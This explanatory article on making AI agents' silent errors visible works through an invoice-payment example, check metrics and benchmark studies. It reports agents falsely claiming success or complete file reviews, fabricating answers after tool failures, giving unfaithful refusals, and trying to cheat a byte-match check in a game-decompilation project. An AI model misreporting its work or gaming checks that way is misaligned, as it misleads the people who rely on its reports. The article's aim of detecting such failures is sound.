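# Designing AI agent workflows so that silent errors become visible

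## Silent errors, loud failures and the numbers that describe a check

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A tool can do anything a program can, such as look up a customer, query a database, send an email or pay a bill. Some of an agent's mistakes stop the work or set off an alarm. Others, called silent errors, leave every log, status code and closing message looking normal. Engineering practices for making silent errors visible range from simple arithmetic on totals to stored links between a claim and its source, but each relies on a check, a procedure that compares an action or a result with something it should agree with.

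In this fictional example, which uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, an accounts department gives an agent 1,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent enters each invoice's supplier, amount and due date in the ledger and pays it, then writes a summary for the finance manager at the end of the month. If 2% of the entries are wrong, there are 20 errors a month. In each, two digits are swapped, a payment has gone to a supplier with a similar name, or the same invoice has been entered twice. None of these errors causes a crash, because the ledger accepts wrong entries just as it accepts correct ones.

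### The harness and one tool call

The model in this agent has no direct access to the ledger. *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that the model emits a structured request, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. That code is the harness, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, gives the relation as agent = model + harness. It dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026.

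*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines a harness more strictly. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools, manage what enters and leaves the model's context, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Checks fall under the last condition. That condition also distinguishes an agent harness from the older "test harness" of software engineering, which runs a program against test cases and observes it from outside. An agent harness acts during the work, so it can, for example, stop a payment.

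Here is one invoice, for 1,480 euros, on its way through.

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, along with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a request that holds an identifier, the name of the ledger tool and the arguments. It has misread the amount as 1,840. The schema asks for a number, and 1,840 is a number.
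3. The harness runs the tool. The ledger's API, the interface through which other programs use it, stores the entry and returns HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success.
4. The harness packs the response into a result block and sends it to the model with the rest of the conversation.
5. The model reads the result and either asks for another tool or writes its final message. In this case it asks for the payment tool, with 1,840 as the amount.

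The error entered at step 2, and no later step caught it. Other errors enter later, for instance at step 4, where the result block has an `is_error` field that the calling code can set to true when a tool has failed. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists both that field and the result's content as optional. If a harness catches a network error and sends back an empty block without the flag, the failure looks like a normal result.

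Step 3 can go wrong even when the harness has no mistakes. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes an agent that asks a catalog how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation gives one filter a slightly wrong name. The API ignores the filter it does not recognise, counts everything that meets the other condition, and returns that number with status 200. With the same fault in the invoice case, an agent that asks for one supplier's unpaid invoices would get the unpaid invoices of all suppliers.

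*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes the route as a chain from the agent through a wrapper (the code that presents an API to the agent as a tool) and the API to the underlying resource. Information can be lost at every connection in the chain. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows the probability that a peptide is active against microbes, but its API omits that field. An agent that uses the API gets a record that looks complete.

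Even a failure that the tool reports can be easy to miss from outside. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has two channels for errors. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error, while a failed API call or an invalid date produces an ordinary result marked `isError: true`. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* states that the second kind is a successful response at the protocol level, so a dashboard that counts only protocol errors won't show it. The specification also lets a tool publish a schema for its output and advises the receiving program to validate results against it. This validation catches a missing field, or text where a number belongs, but not a wrong number such as 1,840.

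### What counts as silent

A silent error is a wrong action or result that produces no signal anyone or anything acts on. A loud failure stops the work or raises a signal at the point where it happens. Singh and colleagues define a tool call's failure as silent when the call appears to succeed, the returned information is not good enough for the task, and nothing discloses this to the agent or user downstream. In their example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then reports on "the records". If the API had timed out and the agent had reported the timeout, the failure would have been loud.

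Crashes, refusals and admitted failures all count against an agent in an evaluation, but they are loud. In a crash, the program stops and the missing output is a signal. In a refusal, the agent declines the task. In an admitted failure, it tries, fails and says so. If the task was to pay an invoice, the invoice stays unpaid in all three cases, but somebody knows it still has to be paid. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) judge failures by this standard, because others can recover downstream from a loud, honest failure but not from a silent fabrication. In one of their runs, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported the sum of those rows, $32,000, as total revenue across all rows. The correct total was $48,750. They call this mechanism silent ingestion because the agent accepts the damaged data on first contact and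 builds on it.

A refusal can reveal that a request failed while hiding the cause. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave models a bank-balance query and a tool result containing garbage characters under the status "ok". They sorted the possible replies into four types. An honest report says that the result was unreadable. A fabrication states a balance with no warning, either an invented one or the garbage itself. A hedged answer passes on the value with a caveat. In what they call an unfaithful refusal, the model says it is unable to access account balances, although the tool exists for that purpose. This refusal is loud with respect to the answer, because the user gets no false balance, but silent with respect to the cause, because nobody learns that the account service is returning garbage.

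False success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the state of the system shows it is not. For example, the bank might reject three payments while the agent's month-end summary reads "all 1,000 invoices paid". The false summary is worse than the rejections alone because the finance manager reads the summary.

The definition includes the words "acts on" because a signal can exist without changing anything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu counts the following two as silent failures, although both produced a message. In one, a component could not find a file, ran without its filter, and logged the problem, but nobody read the log line for five days. In the other, a nightly job failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was an exhausted free quota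 at a model provider, but three layers of software had each removed part of that explanation, so the alert that reached a human contained nothing useful for diagnosing the failure.

### Fail fast, gray failure and fluent text

Engineers wanted loud failures long before AI agents existed. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied outages of fault-tolerant Tandem computers and argued for "fail-fast" software modules, which either work correctly or detect the fault, signal failure and stop. Such a module checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. Shore's *Fail Fast* (2005), a column for IEEE Software, recommended the same habit to ordinary programmers. It advised them to write software that fails immediately and visibly, whereas the common advice was to work around errors automatically. Cloud engineers later encountered faults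 that produced no visible failure, which Huang and colleagues named "gray failure" at the HotOS workshop in 2017. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a service that looks healthy to probes inside the datacenter while an overwhelmed firewall keeps its users out. Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, attribute the major availability breakdowns in cloud systems to subtle faults of this kind.

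Language models add a problem that neither Gray nor the cloud engineers had to deal with. A conventional program that receives an error page where it expects a number will usually break, often within a line or two, but a language model accepts any text as input and continues it fluently. Wu calls the result "fail-plausible" and traces one case. A malformed character in a scraped web page cut short a request to a model, and the server answered with an HTTP 400 error. A logging function wrote that error to the program's standard output, which the calling script was capturing as data, so the cache filled with error messages. A second model, instructed to find themes in the cache, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The most important part of the repair was a single redirection operator that sent log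 messages to a separate channel.

Wu's evidence comes from one system with one owner, and only four of the 22 incidents involve fabrication, but controlled experiments support the same conclusion. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning across large collections of tools, agents never used a returned error message as an argument in a later call, but they did pass on plausible wrong values and treat them as evidence. Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that six models treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. An error that ordinary code can flag early is therefore much less likely to spread.

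### Conditions, invariants and rates

To mark an error, that code needs something to compare with. A precondition must be true before an action runs. For example, before the agent pays an invoice, the ledger must hold an entry for it and no payment against it. A postcondition must be true after the action. After the agent pays the invoice, the bank must show one payment to the supplier for the invoiced amount.

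An invariant holds in every correct state or result. For example, paid invoices plus unpaid invoices must equal all invoices. Dip and colleagues use the same identity to test the API that ignores filters. The harness requests the count with a condition, with its negation and with no condition, and the first two counts must add up to the third. A breach proves that something is wrong, but an invariant can also hold when there is an error. The invoice entered as 1,840, for instance, doesn't change the number of paid or unpaid invoices.

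An exact check fails only when something is wrong. Failing a learned check proves less, because the check is a regularity inferred from examples, such as "this supplier has never billed more than 5,000 euros", and a correct invoice can break it. Dip and colleagues built a harness that withholds a value if it fails an exact check, but only attaches a warning if it fails a learned one.

Five numbers describe how a check performs. In the table, the check on the month's 1,000 invoices flags 18 of the 20 wrong entries and 12 of the 980 correct ones.

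| Number | Definition | Invoice month |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | share of all items that are wrong | 20 of 1,000 = 2% |
| Detection rate, d | share of real errors that the check flags | 18 of 20 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate | share of correct items that the check flags | 12 of 980 = 1.2% |
| Precision | share of alarms that point to a real error | 18 of 30 = 60% |
| Residual silent rate | share of all items that are wrong and pass every check | 2 of 1,000 = 0.2% |

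These rates have different denominators, which people constantly mix up. Here, two alarms in five are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 1.2%, because correct entries are so much more common than wrong ones. Dip and colleagues measured the detection rate and false-alarm rate of an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether another model's work is correct). Given the results of the harness's consistency queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs that contained a fault and 13.9% of the clean ones. These two rates don't determine the judge's precision, which also depends on how common faults are.

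The residual silent rate follows from two of the other numbers. Out of N items, pN are wrong. The check flags a share d of these and misses the remaining share, 1 − d. Divide what it misses by N:

residual silent rate = p(1 − d)

For the invoices, the formula gives 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 2 silent errors a month. Since the formula is a product, halving either factor halves the result. With the same check, a better model that makes 10 errors instead of 20 leaves 1 silent error. The old model also leaves 1 if a better check catches 19 of its 20 errors. Because the second factor is the share of errors missed, the same gain in detection removes a larger share of silent errors when the check already catches most errors. Raising detection from 90% to 95% halves the number of silent errors, while raising it from 10% to 15% reduces them from 18 to 17.

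The two routes are equal only if the check catches the same share of the remaining errors, which it may not. Suppose the better model has stopped making ten crude errors, all of which the check used to catch. Then 2 of its 10 remaining errors still get through, and the detection rate has dropped to 80% even though the check is unchanged. A detection rate depends on the mix of errors as well as on the check, since a check that finds nearly every swapped digit can be useless against duplicates.

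The formula also counts every flagged error as corrected. When Dip and colleagues passed the judge's verdict to the agents as advice, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. At that rate, about 14 of the 18 wrong invoices the check caught would go out for payment uncorrected, along with the 2 it missed.

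## How often agents fail without a signal, and who notices

In a workflow with no checks, an error becomes visible only if the agent admits it or a person happens to notice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents admit their failures, using two sets of recorded runs in which a program had already tested whether each task was done.

### False success in two benchmarks

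The larger set comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service benchmark. A language model plays a customer of an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. The agent talks to the customer and changes records through tools, and a program then checks whether the final records match what the task requires. Advani took 9,876 runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, covering eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs.

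Advani ran a phrase search on the last message of each failed run, looking for claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. Advani classed runs with only claims as false successes, runs with only admissions as honest failures, and runs with both or neither as ambiguous. A human reader labelled 200 of the runs and agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of them.

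| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 6.2% |

The last column is the residual silent rate of a workflow that relies only on the agent's closing message. It varies a lot by model. False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read that model's reasoning and found arguments for why the action should have worked, when checking the records would have shown whether it did.

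The second set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents work with email, payment, music and shopping apps. Its labels don't depend on wording, because the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database as its last step and unit tests check the state of the apps. Advani kept 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success". The figure covers two of the four agent designs, since the other two never write "fail", and it excludes runs that stopped without a status.

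Those two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. On τ²-bench the figure would be about 7%, if every successful run also ended with a claim of success. Much of the difference arises because agents failed more often in the AppWorld runs, which used older models such as GPT-4o. When most attempts fail, a claim of success is weak evidence that the task was done, even from an agent that sometimes admits failure.

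### The customer who can look at the phone

The telecom figure stands out. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can see or change the records, so the customer can't check its claims. In the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues gave the simulated customer 30 tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone. If the agent wrongly says that mobile data is working again, the customer can look at the status bar and tell the agent while it still has time to correct the mistake.

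That would explain the drop from nearly half of failures to 3%, but the evidence is thin. Only one domain is of this kind, with 15 false successes, and Advani reports the pattern without claiming a cause. Telecom also differs in its tasks, which involve finding faults in a device, while the other two domains deal with bookings, orders and refunds. Many of Advani's search phrases come from that second kind of work, so the search may have missed some false claims about phones.

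### Newer agents and incomplete work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. They asked each model to review every file in a collection, for example in a security audit of a billing service. The files fitted into each model's context and all the tools worked. A program then checked the tool records and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file had reached the model.

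In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. In its final report, it falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. About four in five of these reports were therefore misleading. This rate doesn't measure the same thing as Advani's, because an agent can skip a file and still find every problem. But agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

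Kaynar and colleagues injected faults into the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs. Between 6% and 26% of each agent's runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The type of fault explained more of the variation than the choice of model. When a tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended with such an answer. When the operating system denied permission, 15.3% did, and in 78.1% the agent admitted it had failed. Kraishan found the same contrast between explicit errors and plausible wrong values in six models.

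### Judges that read the transcript

A common remedy is to have an LLM judge read the transcript and decide whether the task was done. Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on a sample of the τ²-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the judge tends to give real successes the higher suspicion scores.

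The highest score of any set-up was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached as the judge when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. With the message left in, it scored 0.576. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's own task specification, including the list of expected actions, and the best of them scored only 0.632.

The agent's closing message seems to cause much of the judges' error. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30. Neither group had completed the task, so a perfect judge would have rated them alike and scored 0.5. The actual judges usually rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious than agents that claimed success.

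The same reasoning weakens Advani's second result on judges. On AppWorld the best judge scored 0.54, which Advani counts as another failure. But that test set contained only false successes and honest failures, and the judge had to say whether the agent had completed its task. The correct answer was always "no", and a judge that gave it every time would have scored 0.5. The case against judges therefore rests on τ²-bench, and on models that were no longer the newest by the end of 2026.

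### What word counts achieve

Advani's alternative was a set of small classifiers built on TF-IDF, which turns text into numbers by giving a word or two-word phrase a high weight if it occurs often in one run and rarely in the others. A standard classifier learns from labelled examples which weights go with false success. On τ²-bench tasks absent from the training data, this approach reached an AUROC of about 0.83. On AppWorld, where the "words" were the names of API calls, a classifier reached 0.95 at telling false successes from honest failures. It was typical of false successes that the agent made a long series of read calls and wrote nothing before claiming success. One prediction takes about a millisecond, compared with about four seconds for a judge call.

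When the τ²-bench classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were correct. Advani contrasts this with a detection rate of 13% for the best judge at the same flag rate, but the two numbers come from different mixes of runs. The share of runs that are both flagged and false can be written in two ways:

flag rate × precision = share of false successes × detection rate

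For the classifier, this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, so about 7% of its test runs were false successes. For the judge, whose precision was 58%, it gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. The AUROCs, 0.83 and 0.64, are a fairer comparison because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

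The classifier also transferred poorly between airline and retail runs, scoring only about 0.69 when trained on one and tested on the other. Bringing the score back to between 0.79 and 0.83 took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. Somebody has to establish by other means whether those runs succeeded before the classifier can learn from them.

### Run length as a rival explanation

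A detector can also score well by picking up something trivial, such as the length of a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 660 runs by an agent on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Only 64 of the runs succeeded. Ranking the runs by number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, and ranking them by transcript length gave 0.640, though neither method used the content of the transcripts. An LLM judge scored 0.433 and called 99% of the runs failures.

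These regularities don't carry over reliably. Failing runs were longer than successful ones in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the retail tasks, so a rule about length learned in one domain can make wrong predictions in the other. The AUROC of a detector that compared a run's text with that of successful runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer. The best single detector read the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Its AUROC was 0.787, but fell to 0.679 when Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of length.

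They found a stronger version of the problem in a related task, identifying the step at which a run went wrong. On three sets of runs, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent had given up, and the labelling convention treats the point where it gave up as the decisive step. For the minority of failures where a replay could confirm which action had made success impossible, choosing the last step did little better than chance.

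Naagarajan and Streif didn't retest Advani's classifiers, so we don't know how much such regularities contributed to the scores of 0.83 and 0.95. Advani gives no score for run length alone. It may have contributed on AppWorld, because false successes on the easiest tasks averaged 23 API calls there, while honest failures averaged 37.

Even a detector that performs well above chance produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. The best combination of signals that Naagarajan and Streif tested this way caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of good runs. If 1% of runs fail, about 6% of its alarms are correct. At the same rates, the 1,000 invoices with 20 wrong entries would produce about 13 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and about 7 errors would go unflagged.

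### Twenty-two incidents in one system

Benchmarks can't show how long an error stays hidden, because the test program reveals it as soon as the run ends. Wu followed a personal-assistant system in daily use and sorted its 22 silent incidents into five classes by how each error went unnoticed.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaves unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A text tool aborted on malformed characters and stopped a monitoring script for 7 days |
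| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A parser expected a fixed number of lines, the model left one out, and every later field shifted |
| Software swallows or dilutes the error | 5 | An alert arrived without the cause of the failure |
| A model or fallback turns the error into plausible output | 4 | An error page became a report on a "platform crisis" |
| An operational step is missing, or the diagnostic tool is blind | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

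The incidents stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a task-completion note under a file name that the system reserved for control instructions. The note made the model answer every message with a standard acknowledgement, which another component removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. The 60-day case was a failing backup to an external drive. The operating system was denying access to the drive, and it also denied access to the tools meant to find the cause. Those tools returned empty output, which the diagnosis recorded as normal.

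In the "platform crisis" case, every component worked as designed and all the tests passed. Wu distinguishes the trigger of such an incident from the flaw that spreads it. Here the trigger was one bad character in a web page, and the flaw was that log messages could enter a channel meant for data. Fixing only the character would have let the next error message enter that channel the same way.

People discovered about 70% of the incidents by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu later found in an audit that the governance checks could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance. Reading the output as a user would for half an hour a week, with no coding allowed, revealed more than the automated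 checks did.

These numbers describe one system over eight weeks. Its owner and an AI collaborator run it together and classified the incidents themselves, with no independent reader to compare against. The collection includes only incidents that reached production, stayed silent for a while and ended with a full written analysis. This rule excludes whatever the tests caught, so the near-zero share that Wu gives for unit tests results from the selection and is little evidence of their value either way. It also excludes failures that nobody has found yet, so the longest silence could be well over 60 days. Wu adds that the owner may be unusually attentive. A finance manager who reads "all 1,000 invoices paid" has much less reason for suspicion than someone who reads a shallow digest.

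### What a transcript leaves out

Some judges do much better than Advani's. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 web-agent runs that experts had labeled as successes or failures, and reports AUROCs of about 0.92 for the better judges, including GPT-5.6. Its transcripts list the address of every page the agent visited, which may show more of the outcome than a customer-service conversation does. The same judges had trouble detecting unintended side effects. The general-purpose models among them had F1 scores (which combine precision and detection rate) of only 27% to 34%.

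The information and instructions given to a judge can matter more than the choice of model. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserted single faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply did not change. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged these runs no more often than the clean runs they came from. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 and none of 100 clean runs. But it mostly missed invented promises that Mohammadi added to the reply. It flagged one of the four added sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

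In both studies, the transcript contained evidence of many of the faults, but often that evidence is missing. Kaynar and colleagues wrote code that compares an agent's final answer with the outputs of its tools. When a tool had returned partial data, this check didn't reduce the share of fabricated answers at all, because a total computed from half of the rows agrees with the half that the agent received. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this as a closed-world limit: if the supplied text lacks the evidence that a verdict needs, the judge has to fall back on its prior beliefs.

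A check therefore needs information from outside the transcript. In the invoice example, the ledger request, the stored entry and the payment all give the amount as 1,840 euros, so a careful reader comparing them would find no discrepancy. The supplier's statement, which the agent had no part in writing, lists 1,480 euros.

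## Tasks that are cheaper to check than to do

The supplier's statement exposes the wrong amount only if a person or a program compares it with the ledger, and that comparison has a cost. Verification asymmetry is the ratio between this cost and the cost of the work itself:

verification asymmetry = cost of checking a result / cost of producing it

If a clerk takes three minutes to enter an invoice and 30 seconds to compare the finished entry with the statement, the ratio of checking time to entry time is 1/6. At a ratio of 1, checking an entry takes as long as making it. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) uses the same phrase differently, to mean the gap between the growing capabilities of AI systems and the capacity to check them.

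### From complexity theory to AI training

Computer scientists have studied a version of this ratio since the early 1970s. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it quickly, and in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make their solutions quick to check but slow to find.

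An accounts department can face such a problem when the bank shows a single payment to a supplier with 40 open invoices and the agent has to work out which invoices the payment covered. There are 2⁴⁰ possible selections, about 1.1 trillion. No known method stays fast for every problem of this kind as the list and the amounts grow, but anyone can check a proposed selection by adding up the invoices.

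But the finance manager needs to know which invoices were paid, and a selection that matches the payment can easily be the wrong set. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to select from 40 invoices. If the invoices come to 40,000 euros, there are only about four million possible totals in cents, so on average some 275,000 selections share each total.

Checking can also be harder than doing the task. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Whoever produces something can pick an easy case, while a checker has to handle any case it is given.

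Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025) applied the idea to training AI models. Its first examples are sudoku and crossword puzzles, which take a long time to solve and little time to check. NOTA6's *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, lists Wei's five conditions for a task that is easy to verify: answers are objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check gives graded scores that rank the answers. The "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

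If the law holds, the model probably makes fewer errors on a task with a good automatic check (a smaller p), and the workflow catches a larger share of them (a larger d). Both effects lower the residual silent error rate, p(1 − d).

### What a pass proves

People use "easy to verify" for checks that prove very different things.

| Check | Cost | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| A computer checks every step of a mathematical proof | Computer time | The theorem holds as the code states it |
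| Two totals agree | Seconds | No error has changed one total without the other |
| An expert assesses a business strategy | About as much as devising one | A second person agrees |

TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes on checking the output of theorem-proving software, calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if it finds only faults. A proof checker comes close to both. Checking that totals match is exact and therefore sound, but far from complete. The expert's assessment of a strategy is neither sound nor complete, and it takes about as much work as writing the strategy because the expert has to gather much of the same information and weigh the same options as the author.

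The ratio can also be well above 1. NOTA6 gives the examples of a scientific hypothesis, which takes little time to propose and perhaps years to test, and an article whose facts take longer to verify than the text took to write. Research reports with citations have a similar problem. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that tracing each claim to its source takes a careful reader the most effort.

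### The case for starting with cheap checks

People often recommend starting agents on tasks that are cheap to check. This works only if the check costs less than the work, the check covers the property that matters, and a person or program acts on the result. If all three conditions hold, delegation saves money and most of the agent's errors become visible.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the worker's side of this. A worker who delegates a task pays for the AI and for the check, and then redoes the task by hand whenever the check finds an error. With A for the cost of the AI, V for the check and W for the work by hand, the expected cost is:

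cost of delegating = A + V + pdW

In the invoice example, A is close to zero, V is half a minute and W is three minutes. With an error rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90%, delegating takes about 0.55 minutes per invoice (0.5 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 3).

That sum counts only the worker's effort, not the damage from missed errors. If each missed error does damage equivalent to L minutes of work, the total is 0.55 + 0.002L minutes for checked delegation and 0.02L minutes for unchecked delegation. Checking is therefore worthwhile once the damage from a missed error exceeds about 31 minutes of work, as it probably does for an overpayment of 360 euros. Entering the invoices by hand becomes the better choice only if that damage exceeds about 20 hours of work, even if the clerk never makes a mistake.

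### What checking costs in practice

Even a fully automatic check can take a lot of computing power. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check by compiling the code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recounts that Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an ordinary machine ran out of memory compiling this code, and that the job needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is still little compared with the work of writing a large formal proof by hand. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which people wrote by hand, at about 20 work-years.

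The effort of human review is harder to estimate. Most of the measurements concern code, where an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes for somebody to review and merge into the program. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The effort can vary widely around such an average. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), which measures effort by the number of comments and reviews, found that agents' pull requests tend either to be merged at once or to go through repeated failed revisions.

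By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests took less time to merge than human ones in every quarter it examined. But time to merge is a poor measure of review time. A quick merge may mean that the change was simple, or that nobody read it closely. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, reports that people often open a pull request before it is ready for review, so the wait for the first approval includes time spent writing code.

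In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on each. Writing feedback ranked about 0.8 places lower for AI-authored changes than for human ones. These ranks show how reviewers divide their time but not how long they spend in total, since a reviewer who spent twice as long on every activity would give the same ranking.

A randomised trial by the evaluation group METR did measure hours. Sixteen experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, a result quoted in *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None* (Parekh, 2026). The hours cover the whole task, including prompting, waiting and checking, and the tools date from early 2025. None of these figures compares the time a person spends reviewing a change with the time that person would have needed to write it, which is the ratio the first premise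 is about. When code comes with good tests, a machine can do part of the checking.

### A game rebuilt without a definition of "correct"

A quick check is of little use if it tests the wrong property. Programmers who rebuild the source code of old video games have an unusually good check. In matching decompilation, they write code that, when compiled with the original settings, produces exactly the same bytes as the published game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes much of AI agents' success in this field to that test, which gives a pass or a fail without a human grader, so an agent can work unattended for hours.

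*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of rebuilding a first-person shooter with agents. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had used wrong data types, invented logic and left out logic they treated as unnecessary.

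The reviewing agent could compare the new code with the original game, but the project also aimed to modernise the code, so a difference could be a bug or an improvement. The agents that wrote the code often left comments justifying their changes, and the reviewer accepted these justifications instead of checking the original. Heumann concluded that the project had never properly defined correctness and needed an automatic pass-or-fail check for each function.

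The team added a byte-for-byte check, which the agents at first tried to cheat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. The article reports that the rebuilt code now contains 99% of the game's functions and that 83% match the original exactly. Functions that don't match aren't necessarily wrong, since different machine code can do the same thing. In TPTP's terms, the byte match is complete for the program's behaviour but not sound.

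The check also doesn't test whether people can read the code. Willison (2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, as saying that a good match should look like simple code that a developer of the time might plausibly have written. An agent can produce the right bytes with contorted code, and the check will still pass it.

### Proofs of a different theorem

Even when the outputs are mathematical proofs, automated checks may cover only some of them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction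 that the other two depended on.

This is weak evidence that Lean code keeps errors out. The three withdrawals had one cause, so they count as a single event, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would probably have been in one of those anyway. The better reason to trust the code is that a proof with a wrong sign in a step that matters doesn't compile.

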